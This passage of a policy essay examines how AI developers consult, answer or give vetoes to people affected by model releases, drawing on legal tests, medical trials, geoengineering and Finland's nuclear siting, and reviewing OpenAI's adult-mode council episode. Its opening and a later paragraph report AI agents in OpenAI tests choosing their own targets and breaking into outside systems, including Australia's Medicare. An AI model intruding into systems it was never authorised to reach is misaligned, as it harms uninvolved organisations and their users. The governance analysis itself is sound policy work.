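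OpenAI could hardly have listed Hugging Face, Medicare and a dormant wiki as affected parties before these tests began, because the agents chose their targets while they worked. But it could have recognised that anyone running a system the agents could reach over the internet was at risk, and asked some of these organisations how they would want to be told about a break-in. None of them had agreed to OpenAI's rules or could have opted out of its tests. A company that consults only when it is about to release a model would have reached them too late.

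### Why a general-purpose model is hard to represent

A regulator can find the people who live along a pipeline's route, but general-purpose models have no equivalent of a route. Suresh and colleagues study what they call foundation models, large models that others adapt to many different tasks. They reviewed how developers had sought outside input and found that participants had little say over whether or how a company should deploy a model.

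They call this limit the participatory ceiling and give two causes for it. The first is that companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control, particularly when the law does not hold them liable for downstream harm. The second, which would remain even if a government or a university built the models, is that people know most about their own work and surroundings, while a foundation model is supposed to be useful everywhere. A teacher can predict what might go wrong with a tutoring tool in her classroom, but she has much less to go on if a developer asks whether a model should put respect before clarity.

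Suresh and colleagues therefore propose moving much of the participation closer to where people use the models. Non-profits, unions or local governments would set shared rules and run checks for a single field, such as health care. Patients and staff at a clinic could then decide whether they wanted, for example, a tool that transcribes consultations.

This is a good answer to the risks of tools that people choose to adopt, but it does little about misuse. Even if the clinic turns down the transcription tool, someone using the same model can still attack it. Only the developer's decision about whom to give access and with what safeguards protects the clinic from that. The bodies that Suresh and colleagues have in mind could still help, because they would know what an attack does to a clinic and could tell the developer.

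### Who speaks for a large public

People a developer cannot consult individually need someone to represent them, and at present the developer usually chooses the representatives. Suresh and colleagues object that this makes model builders the judges of what is representative. For example, Anthropic surveyed 1,000 US adults on principles for a model, then kept the principles with high agreement and dropped the more controversial ones.

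A random sample gives everyone in a population the same chance of selection, so well-connected people have no advantage, but it can easily miss small groups. If one person in 10,000 maintains critical software, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no maintainers. People with spare time and an interest in the subject are also more likely to accept the invitation. Many of the others may be undecided. In an August survey cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 28% of Australians were conflicted about AI and 10% were unsure. A sample is better suited to finding out how much risk the public would accept once the subject has been explained to them than to discovering what could go wrong.

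Organised groups have the opposite bias. They know their members' problems in detail, but they exist mainly where people share a strong interest and have the means to pursue it. The inquiry that questioned OpenAI also heard from the head of the Australian Recording Industry Association, who had a clear position on copyright. People who run small, neglected websites are unlikely to have a comparable representative. A group's leaders may also want things that its members do not.

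Expert proxies can describe dangers that most people have never heard of. But they tend to give most weight to the dangers they study, and a developer can pick experts who share its outlook. Most experts also have no more at stake than anyone else, so they qualify because of what they know. A security researcher can tell a developer how an attacker might shut down a hospital, but has no special authority to say how much of that risk the hospital should bear.

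Elected governments have a mandate that none of the others have, and they can force a company to answer. But they are accountable mainly to their own voters, which leaves out people abroad and people whose governments do not hold free elections. They also have their own interests. Australia's government wants American AI companies to invest in the country, and the messages tabled in parliament show its staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready to. Citizens had good reason to want the news sooner, because an agent had just broken into their health scheme.

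Since these methods have different biases, a developer can use one to make up for another. For a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, it could approach software maintainers and hospital associations directly, because they face serious risks they cannot avoid, and use a random sample to learn how the wider public weighs those risks against the benefits. Neither method would give the developer the authority of a government. If it also chooses the groups, draws the sample and writes the questions, it can still steer the results toward the answers it wants.

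### AI systems

AI models would also be affected parties if they had interests, but nobody has established that they do. Despite this uncertainty, Anthropic committed in November 2025 to interview its publicly released models when it retires them and to document any preferences they express about the development and deployment of future models. It did not commit to acting on those preferences, so this is consultation without a veto. The interviews also come too late to influence the release of the models being interviewed.

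## Consultation: its forms, and what it changes

Consultation means asking people for their views before making a decision, while keeping the authority to make it. It requires more of a company than notifying people does, and less than getting their consent. The word covers everything from a web form to a year of meetings, so it helps to look at what outsiders can do in each arrangement and what happens if they disagree.

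| Form | What outsiders can do | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Learn what the company has decided | The decision stands |
| Consultation | Give their views before the company decides | The company may go ahead, but should have considered their reasons |
| Negotiation | Bargain, if they have something the company wants | There is no deal, though the company may be able to act without one |
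| Joint decision | Decide together with the company | The company can lose the vote |
| Consent | Agree or refuse | The company may not go ahead |

Sherry Arnstein, an adviser on citizen participation in American urban renewal, ranked such arrangements on eight rungs in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials hold meetings to steer residents or to treat their complaints as personal problems. The next three are informing, consultation and placation. In placation, officials give a few residents seats on a committee but keep the final say. An advisory panel such as OpenAI's council on well-being would probably count as placation. Arnstein called these three rungs tokenism because people may speak but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Residents share or hold power only on the top three rungs, which are partnership, delegated power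 and citizen control.

The ladder ranks arrangements by how much power residents have, but more power is not always better. Residents can reasonably run a housing estate because they live with most of the results. No group is in that position with a frontier model. If hospitals controlled its release, they would also decide for software maintainers who want it for repairs and patients who might benefit from research done with it. For most people a release affects, consultation may be the most a developer can offer without giving one group power over the others, though it is only worthwhile if it can change the decision.

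### What makes it more than a formality

English judges still decide whether a consultation is genuine by using a test that a court accepted in 1985, when parents in the London borough of Brent challenged the council's handling of school closures. A public body must consult while its proposals are at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow enough time, and conscientiously take the responses into account.

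For consultation on a release, this suggests four conditions. The developer asks before it has decided. More than one option is open, so a strong objection could lead to a delay, tighter limits or no release. The people consulted have enough information about the risk to them, and enough time to think about it. Afterwards, the developer answers their main points in writing, so that others can judge whether it took them seriously.

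Even an early consultation can fail if the people consulted aren't told what the alternatives are. The London borough of Haringey asked residents about cutting its support for poorer households' local tax bills, but did not mention alternatives such as raising the tax or drawing on reserves. In *Moseley v Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court held that the consultation was unlawful. A developer would make the same mistake if it asked hospitals how they wanted to be told about cyberattacks without mentioning that it could restrict the model's cyber functions.

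Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an American federal agency that wants to make a rule must usually publish a proposal, invite written comments and explain the basis of the final rule. Courts have held that it must also respond to significant comments. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), an appeals court refused to enforce a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule setting the temperatures at which producers had to smoke fish. The FDA had relied on scientific data it had not shown to the commenters, and it had not answered their objection that the required heat would make smoked whitefish unsaleable. The agency could have rejected the objection if it had explained why.

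This duty works because a court can refuse to apply the rule. A developer that promises written answers faces no such sanction, although outsiders can still compare its answers with the objections. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that if a company records a challenge only after it has decided, the record shows that somebody listened but not that the challenge could have changed anything. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge the most informative measure.

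### How a model should behave

Most consultation by AI developers has been about how models should behave, such as what they should refuse or how they should discuss politics. OpenAI began in 2023 by offering grants for experiments in public input. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) describes these experiments as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to test methods, not to make any decision.

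In *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), OpenAI summarised the mixed results of the teams it had funded. One team produced guidelines that more than 72% of Democrats, of Independents and of Republicans supported, even on vaccines. But several teams found that opinions changed from day to day, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI. In every session of one project, a few participants thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the majority wanted. OpenAI responded by setting up a team to build public input into its models.

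OpenAI described a fuller exercise in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

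OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. It gave reasons, and so came closer to meeting the duty to answer than most such exercises do. It explained, for example, that participants had judged single conversations without considering whether a permissive rule might allow large-scale political persuasion. But OpenAI chose the prompts, and it did not ask participants whether the proposed changes matched what they meant. The 80% figure also depends on how an AI model interpreted an incomplete set of rules.

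In its survey of US adults, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, and let people write the rules themselves. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how the 1,002 participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. After moderators had removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 275 statements remained. The researchers sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement *s* a score for "group-aware consensus":

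GAC(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

The score is the estimated share of one group that agrees with the statement, multiplied by the estimated share of the other. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other scores 0.72, just under the effective cut-off of 0.723. A statement supported by 99% of one group and 40% of the other scores about 0.40, however large the first group is. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The formula weakens that objection only for minorities that vote alike and are large enough to form a group. A few software maintainers scattered across both groups would have almost no effect on the score.

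The researchers trained one model on the resulting rules and another on Anthropic's own. The first model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well in language and mathematics. Both were research models, but the exercise also had a small effect on a product. According to the March 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic added a principle from the exercise about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

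The training method limited what participants could ask for. Moderators removed the proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because a model cannot learn to do that from a list of principles. A participant who thought the company should not release a model at all would have had no way to say so.

Meta has consulted larger groups by working with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which polls a sample of people, has them discuss the subject and then polls them again. The lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024) describes an October 2023 forum in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered which principles should guide chatbots. Meta's *Community Forums* page lists another forum in October 2024, in which 887 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed how AI agents should interact with users. Jennifer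 Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that the company published the results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. The forums' effect on Meta's own products is harder to trace.

Microsoft's AI division has come closest to consulting at a formative stage. On 14 September 2026, in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026), it opened a public consultation on a draft code of conduct for its models. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the company had already consulted academics and business partners and held focus groups with members of the public. It allowed six weeks for comments and planned to publish a revised code later that year and use it to develop models from 2027. None of its models had yet been trained on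 the draft, so a good objection could still affect the first model trained on the code. Microsoft asked, among other things, whether "human flourishing" is concrete enough to evaluate and how the code should deal with several AI agents working together.

### Where the thresholds should lie

The thresholds in a developer's safety framework bear directly on whether a model is safe enough to release, while opinions about a chatbot's manners have little bearing on it. Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024 agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk "with input from trusted actors". Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) quote this phrase in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, where they argue that industry should not decide alone what is safe enough. The wording lets each company choose whom it trusts, so a company can satisfy the commitment by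 asking its own government and a few specialists, much as OpenAI surveyed 14 experts about its tests for biological capability.

The broadest attempt to collect views on thresholds came from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford, who invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements and also opened a public consultation. Of the experts invited, 166 took part. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports general agreement that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. The experts worried that companies might underestimate risks to stay below a limit. They did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold, which is what a developer would most need to know.

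The survey was useful evidence, but no developer had promised to act on it or respond to it. Its design also shows how hard it is to consult people without narrowing the options. The researchers concede that asking which thresholds would be appropriate may have implied that thresholds are desirable, which some participants doubted.

The European Union consulted on a document with legal consequences, its code of practice on general-purpose AI. The European Commission's AI Office received 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to its *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Independent chairs with no financial interest in the outcome wrote the text. They published successive drafts, so respondents could see whether the passages they had criticised had changed. A developer could also publish successive drafts of its safety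 framework for comment.

### Whether to release a particular model

The best-known case of a developer inviting discussion of a release is OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. When OpenAI announced the model in February 2019, it published only a version with 124 million parameters because it feared that people would use the full model for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

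Between these stages, OpenAI asked for feedback and worked with outside researchers, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). Researchers at Cornell University studied how credible readers found the model's output, and a group at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it. Meanwhile, two graduate students at Brown University built their own copy of the full model, which weakened the case for holding it back. By November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

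The release of GPT-2 met the conditions for consultation fairly well. OpenAI could have stopped after any stage, gave outsiders smaller versions to examine, and published its reasoning. But it heard mostly from researchers, not from people who might receive spam written with the model. Developers still release models in stages, but public discussion of whether to go on to the next stage has largely disappeared.

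OpenAI consulted again before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, but on different questions. In March, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that the company would release such a model and invited developers to say how to make it most useful. OpenAI later asked outside experts to review how it tested whether someone could retrain the models to cause harm. According to the model card, the experts made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the experts considered most urgent. The effect of an AI consultation is rarely reported so precisely, but this review concerned the method of testing, and Altman had announced the release months earlier.

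No developer seems to have consulted the people at risk about whether to release a recent frontier model, or to whom. For the newest models, neither OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) nor Anthropic (Claude Mythos Preview) has described such a consultation.

Industry guidance does not require consultation. *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, written by Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, separates baseline practices from recommended ones. For specialised models, having guidelines on when not to release is a baseline practice, while consulting affected users and gathering input from people affected indirectly are only recommended. The distinction is understandable for a music generator, one of the guidance's examples, but it would be hard to defend for a model that can attack a power company.

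### What being heard does

*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) reports an experiment on how people react to being consulted. An experimenter set a goal for 179 undergraduates working on a task. Some students could give their opinion before the goal was set, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Students heard beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those heard afterwards still thought it fairer than those not heard did. A feeling of control explained only part of the effect of speaking.

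A company could therefore make a release look fairer by holding a consultation that cannot affect it. Listening to the people at risk may show them respect, which has some value of its own, but such a consultation does not protect them. The experiment used students and a minor task, so it shows that the effect exists but not how large it would be among people whose hospital might be attacked.

Consultation can make a decision seem fair, but that impression may not last. In experiments on unequal pay in the late 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger found that having a say usually made people more content with a poor result. But people who had spoken up, got nothing for it and learned that others also thought the result unfair could become more resentful than those who had never had a say. Researchers call this the frustration effect. People consulted about a release can share their views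 of the outcome online within hours, so a developer that ignores them should expect some of this resentment.

The best evidence on whether consultation improves decisions comes from environmental policy. Thomas Beierle's *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (2002) reviewed 239 published cases from the United States in which companies, residents and campaign groups took part in decisions about matters such as pollution and land use. In most cases, the participants improved on the existing plan and contributed new information or ideas. Intensive processes, in which a fairly small group worked toward an agreement, did better than public hearings.

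These findings are evidence against the fear that outsiders only make decisions worse, but they do not prove that consultation caused the improvement. Scholars may prefer to write up interesting or successful cases, and officials may use intensive methods where agreement is already likely. Beierle and Cayford, who analysed the same cases in *Democracy in Practice* (2002), also found that some intensive processes reached agreement by leaving out certain groups or avoiding the hardest issues. The evidence suggests that a developer would do better to work with hospital associations and software maintainers for several weeks than to use an open comment form, as long as it does not exclude the groups most likely to object.

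### When consultation stands in for consent

Emergency medicine trials are a close parallel to imposing AI risks on people who cannot agree to them. A patient who arrives unconscious after a car crash cannot consent to an experimental treatment, yet doctors cannot improve emergency care without testing new treatments on such patients. Since 1996, an FDA rule, 21 CFR 50.24, has allowed some of these trials without consent.

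The conditions are strict. The patients' lives must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must offer the patients a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and where the patients will come from. They must publish their plans and the risks before the trial and the results afterwards. If they can reach a relative in time, the relative may refuse on the patient's behalf. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must approve all this, and the FDA must separately authorise the trial.

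The consultation is meant to bring out objections and local knowledge that the board can use when it decides. The community has no power to make that decision, and the consultation does not amount to collective consent. A community cannot waive its members' rights, and the rule sets no level of support that researchers have to reach.

A trial of PolyHeme, a blood substitute, shows how much consultation depends on other safeguards. Starting in 2003, researchers gave it to badly injured patients at trauma centres across the United States, after holding public meetings and offering bracelets to people who wanted to opt out. Three bioethicists, Kipnis, King and Nelson, objected in 2006 that patients continued to receive the substitute in hospital, where real blood was available and existing treatment was therefore satisfactory. In the published results, 13.4% of the patients assigned to PolyHeme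 died within 30 days, compared with 9.6% of the others. A resident at a public meeting could hardly have spotted the problem with the hospital phase, which was the review boards' job to identify.

Asking everyone at risk from a release to consent is also impossible, so a developer might cite the emergency rule as a precedent. It would then have to accept the rule's other conditions too. The injured patient might have benefited from the trial, but a hospital that an attacker damages with the model may gain nothing from its release. People also can't opt out of cyberattacks the way they can opt out of a trial by wearing a bracelet. And a release has no review board unless a government or the developer creates one. The precedent supports consultation as one of several safeguards, with somebody independent to act on the results.

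### Cover, competence and secrecy

Some critics regard participation in AI mainly as public relations. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) use the term "participation-washing" for exercises that make a system look fair while the company keeps its power and benefits from people's unpaid work. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) warn in *Power to the People?* that companies can co-opt participation and mistake inclusion for influence. One of their better examples is how Māori speakers in New Zealand worked to keep control of recordings of their language. The speakers could negotiate because they had something technology companies wanted, whereas most people at risk from a release have nothing comparable to withhold.

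This criticism fits some of what developers have done. VentureBeat ran an article headlined *Is OpenAI’s moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR?* Years of consultation exercises have changed the rules for models' behaviour but apparently have not delayed a release. Sponsors can also gain from the discussion itself. NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that the share of 393 American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% during Meta's 2023 forum, a difference of about 18 people. Participants may have changed their minds because they learned more, but Meta had an obvious interest in that result.

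Developers should keep consulting, since without it they would decide with even less outside knowledge. A company can make a consultation harder to fake by having somebody else choose the participants and write the questions, and by publishing beforehand what the consultation could change. If a company cannot name any result that would lead it to delay or restrict a release, it should call the exercise notification rather than consultation.

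Others doubt that ordinary people know enough. Huang and colleagues found some evidence for this in their pilots, where participants who weren't given examples were often confused and proposed rules outside the scope of the exercise. Clear examples helped. The researchers also screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because they had problems with the data when they piloted the task without this filter. The filter was sensible for writing chatbot rules, but in a consultation about a release it would exclude many of the people who face the risk without using the model.

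The objection is stronger for some questions than for others. Few patients can judge whether Astra can break into a hardened operating system, but patients can say how long they could manage without their clinic's records, or whether they would accept a slightly higher risk of losing them in exchange for faster software repairs. People can also learn. For the 2023 forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compared participants with a control group, which helps to separate the effect of discussion from that of the week's news. This can show that discussion changes opinions, but not that it improves them, so a developer would still need experts to establish the facts.

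The most practical objection to consultation is the need for secrecy. A developer may not want rivals to learn what its next model can do, and describing a new method of attack could help criminals before defenders are ready. Both are legitimate reasons to withhold details, but not to avoid consultation altogether. Developers already share secrets with chosen outsiders before a launch, as Anthropic did with its partners in Project Glasswing. They can also consult early on general questions, such as which services need protection first and how much notice a hospital would need, without describing any model.

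OpenAI itself gave up much of the secrecy around GPT-6 Astra when it announced the model's possible cyber capability 27 days before the release. In that time it could have asked hospital associations, utilities and software maintainers what they would need beforehand, and published its responses to them with the system card.

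## The right to object: answer, delay and veto

Even if OpenAI had consulted a hospital association about GPT-6 Astra, it could have ignored the association's warning. An objection is a reason against a decision, given to the people making it, and its effect depends on how they are required to respond. Objectors who do not report to the executives making the decision can speak more freely than staff, but they cannot delay or stop a release unless a law or the company gives them that power.

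### Five powers

| Power | What the company must do | What this adds to the justification |
|---|---|---|
| To be heard | Listen before it decides | Facts and concerns it may have missed |
| To receive a reasoned answer | Explain in writing why it is going ahead | Reasons that others can examine |
| To delay | Wait for a set period | Time to investigate, repair or prepare |
| To appeal | Let another body review the decision | A judge with less to gain from the release |
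| To veto | Stop | Protection that does not depend on the company's judgement |

A duty to answer makes it harder for an AI company to hear an objection and then forget it. Suppose a water utility objects that it cannot repair its old software before a release. If the company replies only "We consulted widely", anyone who reads the reply can see that it doesn't address the objection. A decision is justifiable only if the company can defend it to the people it affects, so the company should at least give a written answer to anyone facing a serious risk. If the answer is a bad one, though, the objector can only complain.

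The power to delay gives the water company time to make repairs. It also shifts some of the burden of disagreement from the people at risk to the developer, without anyone having to settle who is right. An appeal decides who is right, and it addresses the developer's conflict of interest in both profiting from a release and judging its risks. The body hearing the appeal needs access to the evidence and the authority to change the result. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, includes dispute resolution among its protocols for four outside assessors, but these do not include a hospital or water company.

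A veto is easiest to defend when the objector alone bears the risk. When other people need what the veto would block, the objector owes them a justification too. A veto can therefore make a decision less justifiable, particularly if the objector does not have to give reasons.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

The best-documented objection by an outside panel to a frontier developer's launch plans concerned adult mode, a planned ChatGPT feature for erotica. Although adult mode was not a new model, it raised the same question of whether to give more people access to a risky capability.

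On 14 October 2025, OpenAI introduced a panel of researchers and clinicians in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The panel would "advise us, pose questions" and help the company work out how people of all ages can use AI in a healthy way. OpenAI added, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". The council therefore had a right to be heard, but the announcement did not promise it an answer, a delay or an appeal. OpenAI had already consulted several members about parental controls, and their advice affected which controls it built first and how it worded messages to parents.

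Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Altman replied to critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the planned age limits to those for R-rated films, according to Fortune (2025).

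Altman's argument is reasonable for adults. An adult who chooses to use such a feature has agreed to most of its risks, unlike a hospital hit by a cyberattack. The argument is weaker if the chatbot makes some users dependent in ways they did not expect, and the argument does not apply to children who get past the age check.

The fullest account of the council's objection is a Wall Street Journal report from March 2026, which The Decoder and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* summarise. The council's eight members reportedly opposed the plan unanimously when OpenAI briefed them in January. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming close attachments to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating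 a "sexy suicide coach".

Neither summary names that member or anyone else at the briefing, and neither the council nor OpenAI seems to have published the advice. It is also unclear whether the council held a vote, since The Decoder describes one while Engadget mentions only a unanimous warning. OpenAI's web page on the council listed six members by June 2026, and no account explains why the other two were missing.

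OpenAI had reportedly told the council that it would go ahead despite these concerns. If so, the company consulted the council after deciding, and the members could at most influence the safeguards.

The most important safeguard was a system that estimates a user's age from their behaviour. According to the Journal, it had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. About 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would mean roughly 12 million treated as adults, though not all of them would look for erotica. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. The reply did not explain why an error rate that other companies accept would be low enough for this purpose.

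OpenAI could let fewer minors through by requiring stronger evidence that a user is an adult, but it would then treat more adults as minors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* reported that some adults were already complaining about this. Deciding how many teenagers may get through to spare adults an inconvenience is a value judgement, so the council's objection deserved a proper answer.

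### Why OpenAI shelved it

OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025. It moved the launch to early 2026 after Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo and told teams to concentrate on the core product, according to Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. In early March the company postponed it again without setting a new date. A spokesperson said OpenAI wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users" and still believed in treating adults like adults.

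Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the feature on hold indefinitely. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an Agence France-Presse article published in The Star, says the company wanted long-term research into the effects of explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. On 6 September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT's restrictions on erotica still applied.

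OpenAI wanted to study emotional attachment, a concern similar to the one the council had raised, which is some evidence that the council's warning had an effect. But two months passed between the briefing and the indefinite hold, and the company gave a different reason for the delay in early March. Sriram, summarising the Financial Times report for Reuters, wrote that employees and investors had raised concerns but did not mention the council.

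The technical problems are a more direct explanation. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI struggled to train models that had previously avoided erotica and to remove illegal content such as incest. These problems could have delayed the launch even if nobody had objected.

OpenAI treated the age checks as a weaker obstacle, defending their accuracy and continuing to use them. Since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company has moved users it estimates to be under 18 to a version with stronger protections. Mistakes matter less in this use because a teenager the system misses gets the ordinary chatbot, not an erotic one.

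Some investors objected on commercial grounds, asking why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that these objections may have been decisive, but that is the outlet's own inference. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* attributes the decision to both investors and internal resistance. OpenAI closed its video app Sora in the same week and said it wanted to drop "side quests".

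OpenAI most likely gave up the product because it was late, hard to build and not very valuable. The council may have helped indirectly, because news of its warning made the launch more embarrassing. If the feature had worked well and promised large profits, the council's remit would not have let it stop the launch. OpenAI still cites the council as an adviser, as it did when it introduced a safety feature called Trusted Contact in May 2026.

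Modest powers short of a veto would have made a difference. If OpenAI had been required to answer the council in writing, the public might now know what error rate the company considered acceptable. If the council could have delayed the launch until independent testers confirmed that rate, its concern about minors would have become a condition OpenAI could meet. Its concern about emotional dependence would have been harder to turn into a test.

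### How the Saami Council stopped a balloon flight

An objector with no formal power can succeed if someone else is willing to act on the objection. This happened with SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, in which Harvard researchers wanted to study whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. They hoped eventually to release up to about two kilograms of material from a balloon about 20 kilometres up. The first flight, planned for June 2021 near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing any particles.

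The Saami Council represents organisations of the Indigenous Saami people in Finland, Norway, Russia and Sweden. In February 2021 it joined Swedish environmental groups in a letter calling for the flight's cancellation. They objected that nobody had discussed the plan with the Saami, and that solar geoengineering could have dangerous effects and weaken efforts to cut emissions.

Harvard had appointed an outside advisory committee, which at the end of March recommended suspending the flight until the researchers had engaged with people in Sweden. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was due to launch the balloon, decided, with Harvard's agreement, not to proceed.

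The flight posed almost no danger to the Saami, so an objection based only on its physical risk would have been weak. Their complaint about being left out was much stronger, and postponing the flight to talk to them was a sensible response. Reasonable people disagree about whether to study solar geoengineering at all, and neither Harvard nor the Saami Council could settle that for everyone else.

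Nobody set an end date for the suspension. The balloon never flew, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024. The lead researcher, Frank Keutsch, said he was turning to other work, so the objection may not have been the only cause. Still, a delay without a time limit can have the same effect as a veto, without anyone having to defend a decision to stop.

The Saami Council's objection probably had more effect than the one from OpenAI's council because of who received it. Harvard's committee published its recommendation, and a separate company had to agree to launch the balloon. OpenAI's council advised the company that wanted to launch adult mode, and the public learned of the council's advice from a newspaper.

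### Finland's municipal veto

Finland gave one group of affected people a veto. Under its Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, the government could approve a major nuclear facility in principle only if the host municipality was in favour. The municipality could refuse without proving that the facility was dangerous.

Posiva, a company owned by Finnish nuclear power producers, studied four possible sites for burying spent fuel and chose Eurajoki, on the west coast. The municipal council voted 20 to 7 in favour in January 2000. The government gave its approval that December, and parliament ratified it in May 2001 by 159 votes to 3.

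Several features made the veto workable. Only one municipality could veto a given site, and Posiva had other sites to consider if that municipality refused. The council had to use its veto before the government's decision in principle, so it could not threaten to close a repository that Posiva had already built. The national radiation safety authority assessed the project separately, so the council did not have to judge the geology on its own.

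Eurajoki also stood to benefit. It already received jobs and tax revenue from its nuclear reactors. Before the vote, Posiva had agreed to lease a manor house from the municipality and lend it money for a new home for the elderly. A critic could call this buying consent. A more favourable reading is that the veto led Posiva to offer something to the people who would live beside the waste, much as Hansson's theory requires that those who bear a risk also gain from it. Which reading is fairer depends partly on whether residents could have refused without hardship. Neighbouring municipalities could give their opinions but had no veto, and future residents had no say.

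Finland's system does not transfer easily to AI releases because a release has no host municipality. The system works better for narrower decisions. For example, a hospital could have a veto over whether a developer's agents may test the hospital's systems, because it bears most of that risk and its refusal leaves everyone else free to go ahead. A hospital should not have the same power over a model's worldwide release.

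Overriding an objection does not necessarily save time. A 1982 US law allowed a state to reject a nuclear waste site but let Congress overrule the state. Nevada rejected the site at Yucca Mountain in 2002, and Congress overruled it within months. Nevada kept fighting in the courts and in Washington, and the repository never opened. A company that ignores a strong objection may likewise later face a lawsuit or a new law.

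### The case against vetoes

If many groups each hold a veto, any one of them can refuse to agree until it gets something for itself. Economists call this the holdout problem. A software maintainer might ask for time to repair a flaw, which is reasonable, or for a large payment unrelated to the model. A rival could fund an objector to slow the developer down. Rules that require everyone to agree also make certain kinds of error more likely, even when everyone is honest.

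Vetoes also favour the status quo, because they let people block a release but not require one, even though withholding a model can also cause harm. A patient who fears an attack could stop a release, but a patient who would benefit from research done with the model could not compel one. Nobody voted on the decision to leave hospitals out of the first group to use Claude Mythos Preview, which also exposed them to risks.

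The benefits lost to a delay are easy to overlook. If an objection delays a model's release by two months, and the model then finds a dangerous flaw in a hospital's software, the patients harmed by that flaw during the delay will probably never learn that the objection played a part. These losses can still outweigh the harm that the delay prevents.

Suppose a release would bring benefits worth 10 units a week but carry a 5% chance of an attack that does 2,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 100 units. If repairs during a four-week delay would halve the chance of an attack, waiting would prevent 50 units of expected harm and forgo 40 units of benefits. Waiting another four weeks might halve the chance again, but this would prevent only 25 units of expected harm and forgo another 40 units of benefits. Judged by the totals alone, only the first delay is worthwhile. People who would bear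 the risk without receiving any of the benefits might reasonably ask for a longer one.

### When delay adds to the danger

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, raises a different objection to delay. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the group's notes blog, argues that companies should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal deployment.

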